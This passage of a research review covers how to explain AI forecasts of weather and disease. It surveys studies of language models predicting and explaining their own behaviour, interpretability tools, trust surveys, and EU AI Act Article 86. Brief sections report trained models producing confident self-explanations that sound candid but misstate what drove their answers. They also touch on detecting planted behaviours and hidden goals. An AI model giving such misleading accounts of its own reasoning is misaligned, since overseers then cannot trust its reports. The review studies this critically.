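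Models can also reach agreement by becoming vague. Some of Pres and colleagues' models drifted towards the rule "be safe" for every kind of request, which is hard to contradict and useless for prediction. Explaining a hurricane forecast with "conditions favour a storm" would have the same flaws. To counter this, the team required the explanation to list what the model would and would not do, and used a panel of judges with conflicting ethical views, who would disagree about a vague rule.

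### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. **Sample.** A language model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, picks out unexpected behaviours and writes a yes-or-no question that detects each one.
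3. **Investigate.** Opus edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways. For each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate classifier counts how often the behaviour still occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 answers. When Opus renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 answers. Showing the function without the surrounding program made almost no difference, so the input names caused the mistake.

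Karvonen and colleagues judge claims by the measured effects of the edits, because the written explanation may be partly wrong. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by at most 15. The false claims are hard to spot because Opus had selected each one as worth testing. The team also discarded edits that changed several things at once, which closes the loophole in the hurricane example. Each investigation costs about $1.90.

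They then trained two models on these results, Qwen3 8B and the much larger Qwen3.5 397B. Each model received one of its own conversations and a proposed edit, and answered yes or no to whether the edit would change its behaviour. After about 37,000 to 40,000 examples, both models had improved substantially on new cases. They also improved on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour and on questions with planted hints, neither of which was in the training data. This is broader generalisation than Hase and Potts found.

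The trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations from outside, so they may not have learned anything about themselves. To test this, the team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict each other's behaviour as well as their own. Neither was better at predicting itself. The models seem to have learned how models like them tend to behave, which another model can learn equally well.

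### When trained explanations mislead

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the models to write open explanations in the style of CHIVE's reports, which list the causes, the experiments that support them and the hypotheses that failed. Five observers of different abilities then predicted the effects of edits, with and without explanations. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest observers but made the strongest less accurate.

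Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation, so a confident mistake in an explanation could make their predictions much worse. The trained explanations contained many specific claims about what would change the behaviour, and these were often wrong. The format probably adds to the problem, because a CHIVE report includes measured rates and a model that imitates one has run no experiments.

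The same fault appears with planted hints. When a user stated an opinion, the trained Qwen3 8B named that opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where it had changed the answer and in 82% of the cases where it had not. The untrained model almost never mentioned the opinion. The trained model's explanations therefore sound more candid, but they don't help a reader tell whether the opinion changed the answer. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%.

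Training on experimental evidence can still produce persuasive but false explanations if the model only learns to imitate the reports. Hase and Potts kept an explanation only if it helped an observer predict correctly. Karvonen and colleagues did not try rewarding their explanations this way, which would be a natural next experiment. This reward might not be enough by itself, since Hase and Potts gained little on general questions.

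### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's own words are unreliable, its internal activity might be a better guide. Karvonen and colleagues gave an outside predictor three tools for reading it:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns the activity at one point in a text into a short description.
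- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, each with a label.

The predictor judged whether each edit would change Gemma's behaviour. These are the AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
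| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Such a behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, which the predictor can already read. The predictor lacks the link between that cause and the behaviour, and the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included this link for only 3 of the 479 edits that mattered.

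In one case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. It filled in "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions of its activity mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor therefore wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

The predictors could read the activity but not change it, because changing it would have been close to running the experiment. The result therefore isn't evidence against the work on GraphCast, in which researchers changed a feature and the forecast hurricane strengthened or weakened.

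### Descriptions that identify without explaining

Natural-language autoencoders produce the most readable output of the three tools, so their training deserves a closer look. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced earlier that year. One copy of a language model, the verbaliser, turns a list of internal numbers h into a few phrases. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the phrases back into a list ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between the two lists:

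error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser gets more reward when this error is smaller. The formula doesn't require readable English, so the developers start the training from ordinary summaries of text and penalise the verbaliser for drifting from that style. The reconstructions capture about 60% to 80% of the variation in the original numbers.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can pass this test without explaining anything. Imagine such a system for GraphCast, and two descriptions of one internal state:

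- "Active inside tropical cyclones; strengthens the forecast storm."
- "Active inside tropical cyclones; weakens the forecast storm."

The first half of each description identifies the state, and the second half says what the state does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the numbers from the first half alone, both descriptions earn the same reward, and the training checks only the identification. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, it earns reward for bringing the numbers closer, whether or not it is true. An intervention would show which description is right, because strengthening the state would make the storm either stronger or weaker.

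The developers' own experiments support part of this argument. When they deleted claims from descriptions, removing a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim on a related subject hurt more than removing an unrelated false claim, so false claims can help the reconstructor if they are close enough. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, and nobody ran this test on claims about what a state does. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

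A good reply to this argument is that descriptions can lead to real causal tests. In one experiment, a model was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its state mentioned an intention to end on "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed the model's activity from each version of the description, and added the difference to its actual activity. The model then ended the line on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this reply, but point out that the evidence came from the intervention, not the reconstruction score.

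They recommend reporting what identifies a state separately from what it supposedly does, and marking the supposed effect as a hypothesis until an intervention has tested it. The developers also advise treating descriptions as hypotheses. This is hard to follow when the question is whether a chatbot has a hidden goal, since there may be no independent way to check. Checking is much easier with a weather model, because researchers can alter the state and look at the resulting forecast.

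### Prediction without an explanation

Someone who only wants to know how a model will behave might not need the model to explain itself. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a separate model to predict this behavior from a single question and the original model's reasoning and answer. It predicts how likely the original model is to repeat its answer, and how much removing each part of the question would reduce that likelihood. To create the training data, they ran the original model ten times on each question and ten times on each shortened version.

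A trained predictor estimated how removing parts of the question would affect the small language model Qwen3.5 2B. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the real effects, compared with 0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.42 for GPT-5.4, which both read the same reasoning. For repeated answers, the corresponding correlations were 0.74, 0.27 and 0.22. The predictor used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that the two larger models did.

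Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. Their evidence is strong for repeated answers. With another target model, OLMo 3 7B, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.32 when they withheld the reasoning. For the effect of removing parts of the question, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714 in the closest comparison, so knowing which inputs mattered hardly depended on the written reasoning.

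In the hurricane example, such a predictor would ideally give the market price a high score and the article on warm water a low one. These scores are still a kind of explanation, similar to a table of attributions, but they come with no narrative that could make a wrong score more convincing. But the predictor is a second opaque model with its own errors, and it needs new training for new tasks. When the researchers applied one to logic problems without new training, its predictions of repeated answers were no better than chance (a correlation of 0.005).

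### What carries over to weather and disease models

All seven studies worked with language models, and none tested a numerical weather or disease model. The easiest next step would be to try this training on language models that forecast events. Developers could combine the accuracy reward that Ye and colleagues used with a reward for rationales that let an observer predict the model's new forecast after someone removes an article or a price from its input.

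The main obstacle is the number of forecasts needed to produce the labels, because forecasts vary from run to run. At the noise level described earlier, detecting a shift of 0.05 takes about nine runs of each prompt. Ye and colleagues trained on 3,965 combinations of event and date. If each had ten pieces of evidence to remove one at a time, the labels would require 3,965 × 11 × 9, or about 393,000 forecasts. Developers would also have to rerun some of these forecasts as training changed the model, to avoid the outdated labels that affected Cheah and colleagues' work.

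Training is also promising for stories written from attribution scores. GraphCast and a tree-based dengue model produce no words, so a language model has to write the story, and developers could train that language model using reruns of the forecasting model. For the dengue forecast, an observer would read the story and predict the result if clinic returns were at their usual level. The correct prediction is 380, and a story that left out the late returns would lead the observer to a wrong one. A health department may have only ten past seasons of data, but it can rerun its model on as many altered inputs as it likes. The altered inputs have to remain realistic, which is harder to achieve for a weather map than for a handful of dengue inputs.

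An outside predictor like the one Levy and colleagues built seems less useful for numerical models. Rerunning a dengue model takes little computing, and a single backward pass through a neural weather model gives its sensitivity to every input.

None of these rewards measures whether an explanation is true of the world. In the invented heat-alert city, a model trained to explain itself would earn the full reward for "An alert adds 40 admissions", because an observer who read this would correctly predict what the model would forecast without the alert. To reward explanations that are true of the city, developers would need the missing records of severe days without an alert.

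Training the model to reflect the true effect of alerts would not help either. An alert prevents 20 admissions, but the model has no data on how severe the heat is. If developers trained it to subtract 20 admissions for each alert, it would predict 80 patients on a severe day with an alert, when 140 would arrive.

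## What explanations do for people who must decide

A health department that receives a forecast of 450 dengue cases may want an explanation to help it decide whether to believe the number, find a fault in the model, choose a measure against the disease, or justify that choice to the public. An explanation that is good enough for one of these uses may not help with another.

### Four uses

| Use | Weather case | Health case |
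|---|---|---|
| Judging whether to rely on this forecast | A neural network and the simulations predict different hurricane tracks | The forecast rises while reported cases fall |
| Finding errors | A forecast failed and its developers want to know why | Reported deaths follow an odd pattern |
| Choosing an intervention | A weather service decides which observations to pay for | A ministry compares vaccination campaigns |
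| Answering for a decision afterwards | A town evacuated and the hurricane missed it | A city had half the cases that officials predicted |

Before Hurricane Isaias, forecasters had to weigh a track towards Louisiana against a neural network's track towards Florida, without knowing why the network predicted Florida. They could not tell from the network's average accuracy whether this forecast was one of its poor ones. An explanation might have helped them judge, for instance by showing that the track depended on one doubtful observation.

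Hu, Han and Liu (2026) give a health example in *Protocol-aware epidemic forecasting across heterogeneous public health surveillance systems*. Hospital admissions seem to fall after a holiday, but the forecast keeps rising. The accompanying rationale attributes the fall to disrupted reporting. This kind of explanation is useful because a manager can check it by phoning a few hospitals.

**Finding errors.** *Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper for ECMWF, suggests using explanations after an event to find out why a forecast fell short. *COVID-19 collaborative modelling for policy response in the Philippines, Malaysia and Vietnam* (Hughes, Ragonnet and colleagues, 2022) describes how, early in the pandemic, modellers noticed a strange pattern in the Philippines' reported deaths. Local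 surveillance staff traced it to delayed reports and to difficulty in classifying COVID-19 as a cause of death, which no attribution method could have identified from the death counts alone.

**Choosing an intervention.** A weather service can change what it observes to improve its forecasts. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that importance scores could help show how much each source of observations reduces forecast error. They add that nobody should allocate money based on these scores alone, because one prediction may have several explanations.

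Independent replacement gives scores of 5 and 0 to the two rain gauges that always agree, but a retrained model could forecast just as well from either one, so the scores don't justify closing the second gauge rather than the first. The scores also measure how much a gauge contributes to the forecast, not whether it makes the forecast more accurate, and a broken gauge can contribute a great deal. To measure the benefit, the service would have to withhold each gauge's data, rerun past forecasts and compare the errors.

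Hughes and colleagues ran a transmission model to project hospital occupancy in the Philippines' National Capital Region with 200,000, 500,000 or 1,000,000 booster vaccinations a month, each with and without priority for older people. This comparison, which a table of attributions for one forecast could not provide, is useful to a ministry if the model's assumptions about vaccines and immunity are right.

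**Answering for a decision.** If an emergency manager evacuates a town because of a 62% chance of a hurricane and the storm turns away, the decision may still have been right, since the forecast gave a 38% chance that the hurricane would miss. A health department that warned of 1,000 cases and saw 500 has a harder task, because it has to explain how many people would have fallen ill without the warning.

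Both need a record, made before the outcome, of the forecast, the inputs, the model version and any explanation the staff saw, so that an investigator could rerun the model. An explanation written months later is much weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a persuasive justification for either choice.

### What users say they rely on

Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, asked people involved in COVID-19 policy what gave them confidence in a forecast. Their online survey enrolled 143 people and covered 46 countries. They also held 13 interviews and analysed 11. The table covers three of the factors and shows how many respondents chose each, by the income level of the country they worked in.

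| Source of confidence | High income (25 people) | Upper-middle (12) | Lower-middle (35) | Low (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the modellers' earlier work | 76% | 75% | 63% | 62% |
| Direct contact with the modellers | 68% | 92% | 54% | 46% |
| Explicit presentation of uncertainty | 72% | 83% | 34% | 23% |

Christen and colleagues conclude that confidence in models often depended less on statistical sophistication than on personal familiarity, the credibility of institutions and shared understanding, particularly in poorer countries. In richer countries, a clear statement of uncertainty mattered about as much as knowing the modellers. Several interviewees said that people had resisted models from abroad, which seemed unconnected to local data and had been introduced without consultation.

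The interviewees did want explanations, but mainly in person, at briefings where they could ask questions. A list of attributions does not answer either of the questions they said policymakers face. One described the policymaker's problem as "more about a binary decision", such as whether to order more tests. Another said that decision-makers wanted to know whether things would get twice as bad, get half as bad or stay about the same.

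Respondents most often reported receiving projections of the impact of interventions (65%), followed closely by the size of the peak (64%). Policymakers were therefore often using forecasts to choose what to change, which requires causal knowledge as well as a good forecasting record.

The sample was small, and Christen and colleagues recruited partly through their professional networks. People who know modellers personally may be more likely to say that knowing them matters. Respondents were also recalling decisions made several years earlier.

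Experience seems to matter to the public too. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, asked more than 6,000 adults about forecasts from physics-based models and possible future forecasts from AI. According to TechRadar's *Met Office finds most of us still won't trust an AI*, 30% were "very confident" in the physics-based methods and 11% in machine learning. The Met Office's *UK public confidence in AI weather forecasts lags behind existing methods* reports a broader measure, on which about 80% would be confident making decisions with physics-based forecasts and about 40% with AI forecasts.

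The Met Office's *Confidence gap presents a potential challenge for AI weather forecasts* reports that about a fifth of respondents did not know how accurate AI forecasts would be, compared with less than 1% for physics-based forecasts. Edward Pope, who led the study, calls the public's attitude "rational scepticism", since people have had decades of experience with physics-based forecasts and almost none with AI forecasts. Presumably few respondents could explain the equations in a weather simulation, so their confidence in it probably does not come from understanding how it works. The survey did not test whether an explanation would make them more confident in AI forecasts.

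Professional forecasters can examine a model more closely, but they also learn to trust it through use. In 2024, Cains and colleagues reported interviews with 16 US National Weather Service forecasters about new machine-learning tools for predicting hail and types of storm. The forecasters' views on whether the tools were trustworthy developed over time.

### A cause can make an event seem more likely

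In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations during the following year. Another estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

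The second combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone:

P(invasion and suspension) ≤ P(suspension)

Yet the average estimate was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave the analysts a reason why relations might break down, which made a breakdown seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among students, who judged an earthquake in California that caused a flood and drowned more than 1,000 people to be more likely than a flood that drowned as many anywhere in North America, whatever its cause.

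Adding steps to a causal narrative about dengue may make it more convincing, but each step makes the whole narrative less likely to be true. "Heavy rain will fall, mosquitoes will multiply and cases will pass 450" is less likely than "cases will pass 450", because cases could also pass 450 in some other way. If the three steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, each given that the earlier ones happened, the whole sequence has a probability of only about 0.45.

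The situation is different if the cause has already occurred. Someone who learns that the Gulf is unusually warm has good reason to raise their estimate of the chance of a hurricane. But if the model already accounts for the warmth, they should not raise their estimate above its forecast. A reader who sees "62%, because the Gulf is warm" and thinks the chance is really 75% has counted the warmth twice. The 1983 experiment did not test this mistake, but it is easy to make when a forecast gives a probability and its reasons together.

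### Stories and plain statements of the same facts

Tversky and Kahneman's two groups judged different events, but researchers must keep the facts the same to test whether the story form itself affects understanding. Deng, Zou and colleagues did this in September 2026 with 240 Chinese-speaking adults, who studied causal graphs about private tutoring and interest rates.

Half of them also read a direct explanation, which named the variables and stated how each affected the others. The other half read a story that put the same facts and numbers into a fictional character's situation. Before the study, the team checked both kinds of text for unsupported causal claims.

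Participants who read the stories answered 91.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 87.9% for those who read the direct explanations. The study's main statistical test found no significant difference (odds ratio 1.55, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 7.10), although a secondary test did. About 77% of participants got all six questions right, which left little room for either format to do better.

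The clearest benefit, about 9 percentage points, was on questions about total effects. For example, tutoring can affect a pupil's test score partly by changing how much the pupil sleeps, and comparing only pupils who sleep equally long would miss that part of the effect. The attribution scores for the cold-weather town had the same gap, because they included only cold's effect in the latest week. A careful story might help an official see what such a score leaves out.

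The stories did not make people more trusting. Trust averaged 5.57 out of 7 with a story and 5.73 with a direct explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but every story in the study agreed with the causal model it described, so the result doesn't show whether readers would notice a false cause, such as the hospital infections that a language model added to the Dammam explanation.

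In a second study, 24 other people could switch between the graph, the direct explanation and the story. Twenty used the direct explanation to check directions, conditions or local details, and 23 used the story or said it was valuable for understanding the context. Seven found the characters or plot distracting. When asked about an ideal explanation, 21 preferred a short version first, with more detail they could open when they needed it. For a forecast, this could mean showing the signed scores first, with the story underneath.

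### Do explanations expose bad advice?

A good explanation should help people reject a wrong forecast as well as accept a right one. Experiments on other tasks have often found that explanations only make people more accepting. In 2021, for example, Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people used models to help them estimate apartment prices. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

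Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. In a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people working on hard mazes accepted fewer wrong routes from an AI when the explanation made the route easy to verify. People can't check a forecast of next week's weather this way, but they can sometimes check a claim in the explanation, as with the late hospital reports.

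In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people understand an image model's faults. Their 1,150 participants studied images with the model's answers, and some also saw maps of the pixels that mattered to those answers. All participants then predicted the model's answers for new images without maps.

One model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the final session, people who had trained with the most useful type of map predicted the model's answers correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. In another test, half of the images were ones that a generally accurate model had misclassified. The maps did not clearly help in that test. Final accuracy was between 54% and 63% with the six types of map, and 59% without any.

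A map can expose a fault if the important pixels are obviously the wrong ones, like a patch of snow. It is less useful when the model uses the right part of the image in the wrong way. Much the same would apply to a weather map that highlights the correct storm but doesn't show how the model responds to it. Colin and colleagues also found that standard scores for faithfulness did not predict which maps would help people, which may be because a faithful explanation can still be too hard to use.

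### Trust and correct trust

Hu and colleagues built EpiMap-LLM, a system that predicts epidemics from case counts and information about how health agencies report and revise them. They asked 12 public health practitioners, such as epidemiologists and hospital capacity managers, to compare it with two other systems. Each practitioner reviewed 30 past situations involving US influenza admissions, chosen mainly because reporting had been irregular. They saw the provisional figures and the three forecasts, but not the systems' names.

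Only EpiMap-LLM's forecasts came with a rationale, which was two sentences long. These are the average ratings out of 5:

| System | Helps to interpret odd data | Confidence to act | Overall trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.15 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
| ContiFormer, a neural network | 2.55 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| EpiMap-LLM, with rationale | 4.35 | 4.10 | 4.25 |

The trial measured practitioners' trust but not whether that trust was warranted. To test that, Hu and colleagues would have had to compare ratings of forecasts that proved right with ratings of those that proved wrong. To isolate the rationale's effect, they would also have had to show the same forecast with and without it, because the three systems made different forecasts and the practitioners may have preferred EpiMap-LLM's numbers.

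The choice of situations also favoured the rationale. Disrupted reporting is a good explanation for a sudden fall in admissions after a holiday. In a week when influenza really was declining, the same two-sentence rationale could persuade a hospital to prepare for a surge that would not happen. The trial also did not include a check that the rationales matched what had driven the forecasts. Hu and colleagues call the results preliminary.

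An invented example shows how people can trust warnings without trusting the right ones. Suppose 70% of a system's warnings of a surge are correct, close to the 68.5% that EpiMap-LLM achieved in a separate test. Hospital managers receive some warnings with a rationale and some without.

| | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings that managers follow | 60% | 90% |
| False warnings that managers follow | 40% | 80% |
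| All warnings that managers follow | 54% | 87% |
| Right decisions | 60% | 69% |

Trust rises sharply, and managers make more right decisions. But they become worse at telling correct warnings from false ones, since the gap between the first two rows shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. They do better only because they now follow a system that is usually right. If they followed every warning without reading anything, 70% of their decisions would be right.

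### Is a good record enough?

If the benefit comes from following an accurate system, people might need only its record. The argument has four steps:

1. Someone preparing for an event needs to know how likely it is.
2. An accurate, calibrated model provides this. Calibrated means that events given a probability of 70% happen about 70% of the time.
3. Past forecasts show whether the model is accurate and calibrated.
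4. An explanation can't improve a probability that is already right, and it may lead people to misjudge it.

This argument is hard to fault for tomorrow's rain, because forecasters can check thousands of similar days and the experiments on over-reliance support the last step. It doesn't extend to people trying to change the outcome, because they need to know about causes.

Its weak point is the third step, because rare events leave a thin record. If an event happens in a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of that share is

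√[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error of the observed frequency is 1.4 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts of 70%, and 14 points after ten. Seven events out of ten would fit a true frequency of anywhere from about 40% to 89%. A health department with ten past influenza seasons has seen only ten peaks. If none of those seasons included a pandemic, the record contains no direct evidence of how the model will perform in one.

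Google Flu Trends had this problem in 2009, when the model, which had been fitted to ordinary winters, hardly responded to a pandemic. Its list of search phrases could have raised some doubt beforehand, since many of the searches were about complications such as pneumonia, which might not accompany a new strain in the same way.

But inspecting the phrases could also have misled people, because the retrained model used more sensible ones and still went badly wrong. An explanation can suggest why a model that has forecast well might stop doing so, but even when the explanation is reassuring, people still need a record of how well the model has forecast.

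An explanation helps with an unprecedented event only if it identifies something the forecast depends on and the user knows from another source whether that dependence will still hold. The hospital manager in the heat-alert city can check this by watching for a change to the rule for issuing alerts. Explanations are much harder to use in a record-breaking heatwave, because forecasters may not know whether a pattern learned from milder summers will continue, and the explanation method may itself be unreliable on such unusual data.

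Developers can also test a model on simulations of events that have not yet happened, as Beucler and colleagues did when they ran their convection networks in a warmer climate. They found that the network without built-in physical laws was inaccurate in that climate, and they could see this without explaining individual forecasts. The remaining risk is that the simulation itself is wrong.

### What EU law requires

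Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation under three conditions:

- An organisation has made a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them to a similar degree.
- The person considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation must then explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. This is mainly an account of how the organisation decided, and Article 86 does not mention attribution scores or require the organisation to explain the model's internal workings. Data protection law has a separate rule for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 also applies when a human takes part, according to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide to the provision.

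Most weather and epidemic forecasts fall outside this right. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Neither kind of forecasting is an area of its own. Mahendran and colleagues say that the Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting because weather warnings are a matter for national governments. A forecast of 450 dengue cases also isn't a decision about a particular person.

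A system that uses forecasts could still count as high-risk because of its purpose. *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, explains that critical infrastructure includes AI used as a safety component in the water supply. A program that controls a reservoir using rain forecasts might therefore qualify. But Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, so it would give people harmed by the program's decisions no right to an explanation. In health, a system that used an epidemic forecast to decide which emergency patients to treat first would be more likely to fall under Article 86, since Annex III lists emergency patient triage under essential services.

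Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems but, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, did not change the list in Annex III. The postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, under the amended *Article 113*.

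The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so on its face it already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, but they are not binding, as Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes.

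The Act also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly and notice when something is wrong. Mahendran and colleagues recommend that weather services adopt voluntary codes with similar requirements for human oversight. A service could test whether explanations help staff meet such a requirement by including known bad forecasts in a trial and counting how many the staff catch with and without explanations.
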